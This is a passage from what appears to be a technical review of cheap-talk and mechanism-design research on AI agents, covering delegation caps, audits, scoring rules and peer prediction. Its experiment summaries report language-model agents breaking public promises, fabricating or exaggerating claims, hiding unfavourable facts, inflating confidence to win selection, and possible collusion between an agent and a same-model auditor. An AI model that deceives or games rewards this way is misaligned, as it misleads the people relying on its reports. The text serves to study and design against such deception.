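Suppose half of the agents can take actions up to 0.8 and the other half up to 1. If the weaker agents have a bias of 0.40 and the stronger ones 0.10, the best caps are 0.60 and 0.90. The stronger agents get the higher cap, so no agent has a reason to underperform.

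If the biases are reversed, the designer would like to leave the weaker agents alone and cap the stronger ones at 0.60. The stronger agents would then feign weakness so that they could act up to 0.80, so testing gains the designer nothing. The designer does best by giving everyone the same cap of about 0.71, which is too tight for the weaker agents and too loose for the stronger ones. Its expected loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it could observe skill directly.

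Bias may also rise with ability at first and then fall. Bergemann and colleagues show that in that case the designer should put a middle range of agents under one cap and give more freedom to agents that prove they are above that range. A developer that ties permissions to test scores needs independent evidence of how bias varies with ability, because the scores cannot provide it.

### Handing over the decision

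A receiver can also stop asking for reports and let the informed agent decide. With b = 0.12, the scheduler's loss is then 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium of unverified talk. The requester's information is worth more to the scheduler than control over the grant, and most of this information is lost when the requester has to persuade the scheduler.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that giving the informed agent full discretion generally serves the decision maker better than talk, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. In the uniform case, full discretion is better whenever talk conveys any information. Capping the agent's discretion is better still, and gives the decision maker an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3 for biases b up to 1/2.

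| Bias b | Best unverified talk | Full discretion | Discretion up to a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Once the scheduler delegates a decision, it has to let the agent's choice stand. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the party that delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A cap announced in advance differs from a veto because the scheduler does not use the agent's choice to decide whether to overrule it.

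Delegation is less safe when the receiver does not know the bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that the expected loss from full discretion is then the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.24, the loss is 0.0288, twice what it would be if the bias were certainly 0.12. Capping the action at 0.83 reduces the loss to 0.0209. When the action has no natural upper limit, even a one in a hundred chance that the bias is 1.2 instead of 0.12 roughly doubles the loss from full discretion.

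Asking for advice can then be the better choice. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found this in *Communication Breakdown*, which adds uncertainty about the expert's bias to Crawford and Sobel's model. When a requester on the cluster is equally likely to have a bias of +0.30 or −0.30, the scheduler loses 0.090 if the requester sets its own grant, but only 0.058 if the requester sends an unverified message.

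These comparisons also assume that the worst the agent can do is choose a somewhat wrong number. An agent that controls a payment account or a production database can do irreversible damage. Handing over such a decision is unsafe unless the receiver knows the agent's aims well or can firmly limit its actions.

### Where incentives alone fail

Incentives by themselves cannot secure useful and honest reports, or cost more than the reports are worth, in several situations:

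- The bias is large and nothing backs up the report. On the cluster, direct talk conveys nothing once a known bias reaches 1/4. At 1/2, even capped discretion is worth no more to the scheduler than ignoring the requester.
- Nobody can check the claim later. Fines, warranties and scores for forecasts then have nothing to respond to. Peer scores may still help, but they need another agent with related information.
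- A lie is worth more than the liar can lose. The scheduler then has to check most reports if it can undo the lie, and no amount of checking is enough if it cannot.
- The designer does not know what the agent wants. The price of 0.24 per unit that keeps a requester with a bias of 0.12 honest leaves one with a bias of 0.30 asking for 0.18 too much. A price can cancel the average bias but not the variation around it.
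- The agents collude. Traders can invent values to collect a subsidy, and an auditor built on the same model as the agent it checks may let false reports through. A fine that deters each agent separately may not deter a group whose members cover for each other.

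## Experiments in which AI agents send unverifiable messages

Researchers tested cheap talk on people before testing it on AI agents. Cai and Wang (2006) had people play Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory. Senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but they still revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, used a simpler game to look for the reason. In their experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played it in teams of two. The state is blue or green with equal probability. The sender says "blue", "green" or "either", and the receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The payoffs depend on the receiver's choice and the state.

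| Receiver's choice | Payoffs if the state is blue | Payoffs if the state is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 for each side | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
| Y | 10 for each side | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
| Z | 50 for each side | 50 for each side |

A sender that sees that the state is green does not want the receiver to know, because the receiver would choose Y and leave the sender with 10. In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and gets 50. The students playing the receiver averaged 57.56. Senders said "blue" 93% of the time when the state was blue. When it was green, they said "either" 53% of the time and "blue" 43%.

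The students had to justify their suggestions to a teammate in writing, which let Lafky and colleagues see what each expected of the other side. Most truthful messages were best replies to those expectations, although the expectations were not the ones equilibrium requires. For example, if receivers take words literally, "either" is the best message in the green state because it leads them to choose Z. Students' behavior in a separate dice task, where their reports could mislead nobody, did not predict well who told the truth in the game. These results suggest that the extra honesty came mainly from beliefs about the receiver rather than from an aversion to lying.

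### Agents trained on the payoff itself

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play a coarse version of the cluster game. The state is one of six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender has six messages with no prior meaning, the receiver has eleven actions, and the payoffs are the usual squared losses.

Each program keeps a table of how well each choice has paid in each situation. The sender's situation is the state, and the receiver's is the message it has just received. After every round, the program updates the entry Q for the choice it made:

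Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Here r is the payoff the program just received. The program makes each choice with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so it favours choices that have brought high payoffs. As τ shrinks towards zero, the program gradually stops experimenting. Neither program remembers earlier rounds, so they cannot build reputations or punish lies.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5. All of them converged, most to an equilibrium. At the few biases where play did not reach equilibrium, a program could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy.

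The programs communicated less as the bias grew. Reporting all six states honestly is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, half the distance between neighbouring states, but the programs did so only when the bias was close to zero. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended up in the most or second most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has three messages: one for a state of 0, one for 0.2 and 0.4, and one for all higher states. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling. The programs came closer to the best equilibrium when they reduced their experimentation more slowly.

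In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this.

They also suggest that their programs resemble people, citing Cai and Wang as evidence that people communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. But Cai and Wang found that people communicate more than it allows. The programs are closer to the theory than people are, probably because the programs start without a shared language and learn only from payoffs.

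### Language models in the same game

Language models start with a shared language and, in the experiments so far, do not learn from the payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role, with biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. In the neutral prompt, they gave the model the need to six decimal places, the bias and both payoff formulas, and asked for one short message without an explanation. Every condition used the same 200 randomly drawn needs, and the study collected 39,569 messages.

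The researchers chose four of the models in advance: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

The models usually reported the need plus the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much this report reveals using *normalized mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the need that a message removes. It is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation.

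| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The averages leave out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its answers. The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but at b = 0.12 they still carried 4.5 times as much information as messages in the best equilibrium. If every report equaled the need plus b, a receiver could recover every need, so the decline means that some reports did not follow this pattern at larger biases.

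Like people, the models revealed too much. The explanation that fits the students may also fit the models, because a sender that expects the receiver to take its report literally should add exactly b. A moderate aversion to lying could produce the same reports, and so could a habit of asking for what one wants. Telling the model that the receiver always subtracts b could distinguish these explanations, because a sender that reasons about the receiver would then add 2b.

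### Why vagueness would not have paid

The researchers used a statistical rule in place of a second agent. After collecting a model's reports, they fitted the rule to predict the need from the message, and treated its prediction as the scheduler's grant. This rule corrects for any regular exaggeration, so the sender's expected loss is again the receiver's loss plus b².

The sender cannot reduce the b² part of its loss, so it does best by revealing everything, which minimizes the receiver's loss. At b = 0.12, the sender's loss is 0.0144 under full revelation and 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. The models' median loss at this bias was 0.0163, so they did far better with their reports than they would have in the equilibrium.

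Their strategy is not an equilibrium, because a sender could gain by exaggerating further to a scheduler that always subtracts 0.12. In the experiment, however, a model that always added 0.24 would have gained nothing, because the scheduler's rule would have been fitted to that habit. The models were in effect senders that commit to a strategy before the receiver responds, and such senders do best by revealing everything. So the results don't show what the models would do where exaggeration or vagueness would benefit them.

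### A hint about the intervals

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium if prompted. They told each model that equilibrium messages report intervals, and how many intervals the best equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four other models almost never named a correct interval.

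The hint made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as expected from the calculation above. Without the hint, none of the reasoning models used the equilibrium intervals. This is unlikely to be because they misunderstood the payoffs, since they correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions.

A model might produce the right intervals by working out the equilibrium or by recalling a standard formula. As a control, the researchers told the models there were two more intervals than the correct number. At b = 0.12 they asked for four, although the formula would then give the first interval a negative length. Gemini 3.5 Flash named an interval from the true equilibrium despite the false number in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number, using labels such as "Interval 9", so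 its earlier success may have come from applying a formula to whatever number it was given. Gemini may still have recalled the formula, which is probably in its training data.

The first analysis of these answers was badly wrong. The program took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the needs. This method works for "0.62", but it treats "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, yet the program classified it as using only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote separate rules for numbers, intervals and labels, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

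They found the error by checking the text of the messages, without fitting anything. Other studies that use a fitted reader face the same risk, because a low information score can come from vague messages or from a reader that decodes their format incorrectly. A reader based only on sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, wrongly classified near-full revelation as babbling.

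### Promises about future actions

On the cluster, the need is fixed before the requester reports it, but agents also announce what they intend to do, and they can change their minds afterwards. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such announcements in six games, each with five agents and ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action. Afterwards the agents saw everyone's choices and rated how much they trusted each other.

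The table shows how often agents acted against their own announcements when all five used the same model.

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
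| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must give up a small gain, or all who hold back lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Contributions help everyone but cost the contributor | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude kept their word most often in the Weakest Link game, where all agents do best if everyone makes the highest effort. This fits the theory, but the degree to which interests conflict isn't the only factor, since the three models behaved very differently in the same game.

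A broken promise also doesn't show that anyone gained or lost by it. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 that each gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. An agent that makes the same announcement every time tells the others nothing, whether the announcement is true or false.

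Some agents became more truthful without becoming more cooperative. All Claude agents broke their promises in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their payoffs remained at 2.00 because they kept ordering the expensive dish, though they mostly stopped hiding it. But in the Public Goods game, Claude agents' promises became more reliable and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07.

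Nearly every promise that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke in the Diner's Dilemma contradicted a private plan the model had already written. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, this was true of only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises. The plans are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also asked the model separately what it would do and what it would say, and told it to maximise its outcome. These instructions may have suggested lying.

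*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, found that nine models broke their promises in about 57% of scenarios. Most of the models wrote nothing to show they were aware of breaking them. Whether researchers ask for a plan may therefore affect how deliberate the deception appears.

### When different models share a game

Payoffs differed widely in groups that mixed models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 to their 2.37. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after seeing the others' promises. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

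The payoffs alone cannot establish this. Llama would lose in the same way if it tended to order the cheap dish whatever the others said, and in all-Llama groups it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents instead earned 2.85 more per round than the others. Running the same groups with scrambled announcements would show how much of the difference comes from trust. Until that is done, it is safer to conclude that an agent's results among copies of itself do not reliably predict its results among other models.

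### Messages that steady play or increase cooperation

Several studies report that cheap talk improves how language models play, but do not measure whether the messages are true. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) ran 19,200 pairs of small open models through ten rounds of four two-player games. Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time with a one-sentence message before each choice. Average payoffs were also higher with messages in all four games.

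This score measures how persistent the actions are. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects in every round would get a perfect score. Much of the improvement came from two models that switched actions in almost every round without messages.

An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages reduced this variation for most combinations of model and context. This doesn't show that the messages were truthful, because a group of consistent liars could also produce a smooth curve.

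Cooperation rates are closer to what users care about, but a high rate is weak evidence of honesty if the game gives agents no reason to lie. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, a player that hunts a hare always gets 3, and a player that hunts the stag without the full group gets nothing. They cite earlier work that found one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In this Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading others to hunt the stag, so agents can coordinate through honest messages without having to resist a temptation to lie.

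El Mir and colleagues then programmed one player to announce "stag" but always hunt the hare. This made full cooperation, which had occurred in 77% of rounds, impossible. The share of other players hunting the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Because the deceiver was programmed, the experiment shows how models respond to being deceived, but not whether they would deceive others.

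The prompt's description of the channel could affect cooperation more than the messages agents received. When the prompt told agents that they saw only their two neighbours' messages, the full group cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention this restriction, the full group cooperated in every round. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing the restriction.

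### Whether a prompted payoff is a real incentive

The payoff is an incentive in the strict sense for Condorelli and Furlan's programs, because nothing else changes their behavior. With the language models, the prompt only describes a payoff. The models receive nothing when the experiment ends, and their weights stay the same whatever they score.

The amount the models added to the need followed b, so they do use the statement. But other instructions can have a stronger effect. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma with messages. All agents faced the same payoffs, but the prompt gave each one a private persona. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for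 their own benefit.

Neutral agents broke 1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. A message from a neutral or benevolent agent carried about 0.5 bits of information about its next action, where 1 bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A message from a deceptive agent carried 0.02 bits, because these agents usually promised to cooperate regardless of what they did next. The neutral agents may have been honest for strategic reasons, since they expected to meet the same partner again and did not know when the game would end.

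Agents gained more from the same lies in a four-player game with a shared resource, where the others could not exclude a player who cheated. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round when the agents could send messages, and 3.76 when they could not.

These experiments are fairly direct evidence of how the tested models act on goals that an operator writes into their prompts. They are weaker evidence of how models act on interests acquired in training, because a model may treat a stated payoff as a role to play. Similarly, promising models an outcome they ranked highly did not make them write better.

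They also don't show how a requester would report if its developer trained it on the grants it won. Condorelli and Furlan's results suggest that it would gradually shift from reporting its need plus b to reporting intervals, provided the scheduler was learning too. Testing this would require training language models as sender and receiver against each other, with the stated payoff as the actual reward.

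## Experiments with evidence, audits and rewards

In the cheap-talk experiments, agents had no way to prove what they said and earned nothing for being accurate. Other studies add evidence, audits or rewards that should make honesty worthwhile for language models. These measures work only if the sender can tell that honesty is in its interest and the receiver has good reason to believe that it is.

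### Buying checks from a limited budget

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car, each graded from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of these facts, such as an applicant's coding test score, but not the others, such as teamwork. The sender chooses which facts to state and what grades to claim, pays a small cost for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can then buy a few checks, some of them unreliable, before it estimates every fact.

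The receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus what it spends on checks. The sender gains when the receiver's estimates of some facts are accurate and when its estimates of others are high. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for the round and still pays for the claims.

Five models played both roles, and each pair played 90 rounds of each size. The table shows how the models behaved as senders in the 12-fact games. Fabrication is the gap between claimed and true grades on checkable facts, exaggeration is the same gap on uncheckable facts, and omission is the share of facts left out, all weighted by importance.

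| Sender | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Omission | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Agents gained little or nothing by lying about checkable facts. GPT-5-mini fabricated a fifth as much as Grok and earned the same, while GPT-4.1 mini told no lies and earned more than Gemini.

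The size of the penalty helps explain this. A lie about one fact of average importance can add at most 1/12, or 0.083, to the sender's reward. The three best senders collected about 0.65 before deductions for their claims, and a sender that is caught loses all of it. The lie therefore stops raising the sender's expected reward once the chance of a reliable check reaches 0.083/(0.65 + 0.083), or about 11%. Receivers could check two to four of the six checkable facts, so fabrication made sense only if the sender could guess which claims would escape a reliable check. In the 24-fact games, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok, which they caught far less often, overtook Kimi as the best sender.

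These figures don't show how often the models would lie unprompted, since the instructions told senders to be persuasive and to maximise their payoff.

As receivers, the models differed much more in how much they spent on checks than in how accurately they judged claims. In the 12-fact games, accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, while spending ranged from 0.28 to 1.03. GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as GPT-5-mini but spent so much that its average payoff was −0.20, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5-mini.

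Receivers also drew few conclusions from silence. In the 24-fact games, every sender left out facts that made up at least half of the total importance. On average, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing facts at almost exactly the values they would have expected before any message. Under full unravelling, a missing fact would be the worst possible news. It need not be here, because claims cost money, but receivers should still lower their estimates of missing facts when the sender wants a high estimate.

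To test the effect of verifiability, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok send messages to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. When claims were free to make and GPT-5-mini couldn't check them, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When GPT-5-mini automatically learned the true grade of every fact Grok mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared, but Grok left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini was most accurate under automatic verification and least accurate with no checks. The experiment used only one pair of models. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of checking.

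The researchers then wrote a playbook to help Grok spend less on checks when it was the receiver. For each round of the tournament, they found the receiver that had done best against the same sender. They calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and their average spending, then put the figures in Grok's prompt along with a spending cap 25% above that average. Grok's payoff rose by 0.8% in the small games and 6.5% in the large ones. In the large games, it spent 19% less on checks without becoming less accurate.

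The test replayed the senders' original messages, so no sender could react to the new checking pattern. A sender that knew the playbook could lie where the playbook's advice is not to check. The random audits in the theory avoid this weakness because a sender cannot predict them.

### Clients who could verify the treatment but stayed away

Verification may also cover the wrong fact. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies markets in which an expert, such as a mechanic or a doctor, knows better than the client what the client needs. In each market, four experts compete for four clients. A client's problem is equally likely to be small or large, and solving it is worth 10 to the client. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Experts post a price for each treatment before they diagnose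 anyone. A client that visits no expert gets 1.6.

Erlei compared three sets of rules:

- Under no rules, an expert can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.
- Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment it received, so the expert must charge the price of that treatment.
- Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge.

In theory, verifiability is enough for the client to get the right treatment. An expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to give the wrong one. The client pays 5 on average and gains 5.

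Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role, in 40 markets for each combination of rules and instructions to the experts. No client approached an expert under verifiability or when there were no rules, but all of them did under liability.

Most experts' prices justified this caution. In a related experiment with human clients, the same model charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one under verifiability, earning 2 and 1 respectively. It always gave the cheap one. A client that expects this gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.6 it gets by staying away.

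Under verifiability, clients could verify the treatment but not the diagnosis. Experts told to maximise the total payoff of both sides charged equal margins and treated clients honestly, but clients still stayed away. They couldn't see the expert's instructions, and equal margins remove the reason to cheat without giving the expert a reason to be honest. Each group of clients therefore earned only 6.4, the payoff for staying away, although a working market could have produced 24.

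Under liability, clients no longer had to trust the diagnosis, but the price they were charged depended on the experts' instructions. Experts told to care only about fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time. Those told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from client to expert without changing the total.

Human clients reacted strongly to an expert's stated aims. In a further experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Without rules, showing clients the chosen objective raised the share that approached an expert from 66% to 80% and lowered the share that chose a self-interested Claude expert from 53% to 11%. These clients could rely on the displayed objective because the experimenter guaranteed it, but an operator dealing with strangers could display one objective and give its agent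 another.

Signals that work among people may also mislead when a model copies them. After Erlei gave Claude 300 records of human markets, it began to charge the same margin on both treatments under verifiability, as many human experts do. Human clients approached it 67% of the time, about as often as they approached human experts. But Claude still gave every client the cheap treatment, and groups of four clients earned 4.8 on average, less than they would have earned if they had all stayed away.

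Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may set prices and place trust differently. The other models Erlei tried at the time had trouble even following the game.

### An auction in which inexact bids cost nothing

In the expert markets, honest treatment was never better for the experts than cheating, unless their instructions changed that. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests a rule under which a truthful report is always at least as good as any other. Three agents bid for one item, which they value at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

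When Llama 4 Scout played, the agent that valued the item most bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. It won every auction with both models.

The smaller model's inexact bids did not reduce its earnings. If the others bid truthfully, any bid above 65 wins the item for 65 and earns 25. Precision would have mattered if the highest rival bid had been closer to the agent's own value for the item. Against a bid of 80, an agent that bids 75 misses a gain of 10, and against a bid of 95, one that bids 100 wins the item at a loss of 5. The experiment therefore does not show whether Llama 3.1 8B would bid more carefully when mistakes reduce its earnings.

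Llama 4 Scout may have made its 30 truthful bids by simply repeating the value in its prompt, without understanding the auction's rule. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid could test this, because a bidder that understands that rule should bid less than its value.

### Confidence reports that decide who is selected

Zhou and colleagues used a task in which agents could gain by exaggerating their confidence. Six agents, built on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed documents in response to a web search. The two agents that reported the most confidence in their proposals won slots. The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, then kept its documents the same and asked for its confidence again under different payment rules.

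Offering a slot as the only reward raised reported confidence by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that should have missed the cutoff still crossed it, since a small exaggeration incurs only a small penalty and can win a whole slot.

In a second experiment, each agent received a table with the expected payoff of each report it could make. The table did not mark the best report, and the agent still chose which one to make.

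| Payment rule | Payoff table? | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Slot only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Slot and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Slot and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| The same, minus the slot's value | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Full rule, with pivot charge | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

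With the plain Brier score, agents that could see a table of their payoffs exaggerated more often than agents that couldn't. A slot was worth 1, more than the expected score an agent could lose by exaggerating, so exaggerating to cross the cutoff was always worthwhile. The agents without a table had been more honest than their incentives justified. Better reasoning about payoffs can therefore make an agent less honest if the reward rule is flawed.

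The full rule pays each agent

−G − C + (z/ε)(xy + ηS)

G is the benefit of being selected, and subtracting it removes the direct temptation to exaggerate. C is the pivot charge for displacing others. The rest depends on an audit, which happens with probability ε. The variable z is 1 if the platform audits the agent and 0 otherwise. The slot's value, x, is zero for an agent that is not selected. The variable y is 1 if the agent's proposal turns out to be relevant and 0 if not. S is the Brier score, and η is its weight.

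The platform divides each audited credit by the audit rate ε to make up for the audits it skips. At a rate of 10%, it multiplies each audited credit by ten, so the average payment is the same as if it audited everyone. An agent with belief q therefore expects xq − C plus its expected score, and that score is highest when the agent reports q.

Rare audits, however, make payments erratic. Suppose a selected agent would earn a credit of 1.9 if the platform always audited it. If the platform audits it only 10% of the time, the agent receives 19 when audited and nothing otherwise, but it pays the pivot charge every time. In simulations of the web task, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high at this rate as with full auditing. In a task where agents diagnosed database faults, it was 30.1 times as high. The platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

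The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about average payments. A small operator might not be able to afford a long run of unaudited rounds, and the platform must keep enough money for the occasional large credits.

The pivot charge makes the rule more tolerant of mistakes. In simulations where a program chose each agent's report from slightly noisy payoff estimates, the charge reduced the share of reports that led to a different selection than an honest report would have, from 18.6% to 11.2%. With all the reports combined, the right agents won slots in the right order in 41.0% of cases without the charge and 59.7% with it. When the platform misjudged the slot's value by 5%, the rule made exactly the right selection about 15% of the time without the charge and 46.5% with it. When the platform knew the value exactly, the rule was right every time, with or without the charge.

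The language models followed the simpler rule more accurately. With the payoff table, they made exactly the right selection in 92.5% of queries without the pivot charge and 85.5% with it.

These results show that the agents could choose well from a table of payoffs. Zhou and colleagues did not test either corrected rule without the table, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents understood why honesty was best. On a real platform, someone would have to give each agent a payoff calculator that it trusts and that keeps its private belief secret.

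### Training on answers that nobody has checked

The audits by Zhou and colleagues require someone to establish whether a proposal was relevant. Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction, which needs no such check. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

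log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before)

A participant earns 0.92 if its answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages the results. A separate score rewards each expert for reporting honest probabilities.

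To test the method as a training reward, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive, and had a model with only 135 million parameters score them. They built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, and it regained more than it did when a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the answers directly.

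This reward changed the model itself, unlike a payoff described in a prompt. But the researchers fixed the pairs before training, so the model could not search for new answers that fooled the small expert. Training that lets a model search for high-scoring answers would be a harder test. Most of the answers also came from honest copies.

The theory gives these experiments little support. Different models may not share the same prior, and the proof for that case needs a large pool. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

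(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

ε is the most an agent can gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L₀ limits how far the agents' priors can differ. With I₀ and L₀ both at 1, four possible answers, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Free text has far more possible answers, so it would need larger pools. The formula gives a sufficient size, so smaller pools may work, but the training experiment used only four participants and one expert.

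Surprisingly, small experts often worked better than large ones. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Zero means no relationship. Even good scores have fairly low correlations here because correctness is a yes-or-no measure.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge's direct rating |
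|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. A strong expert can predict the other answer without help. This explains why the signal fades as experts get stronger, but not why it becomes negative.

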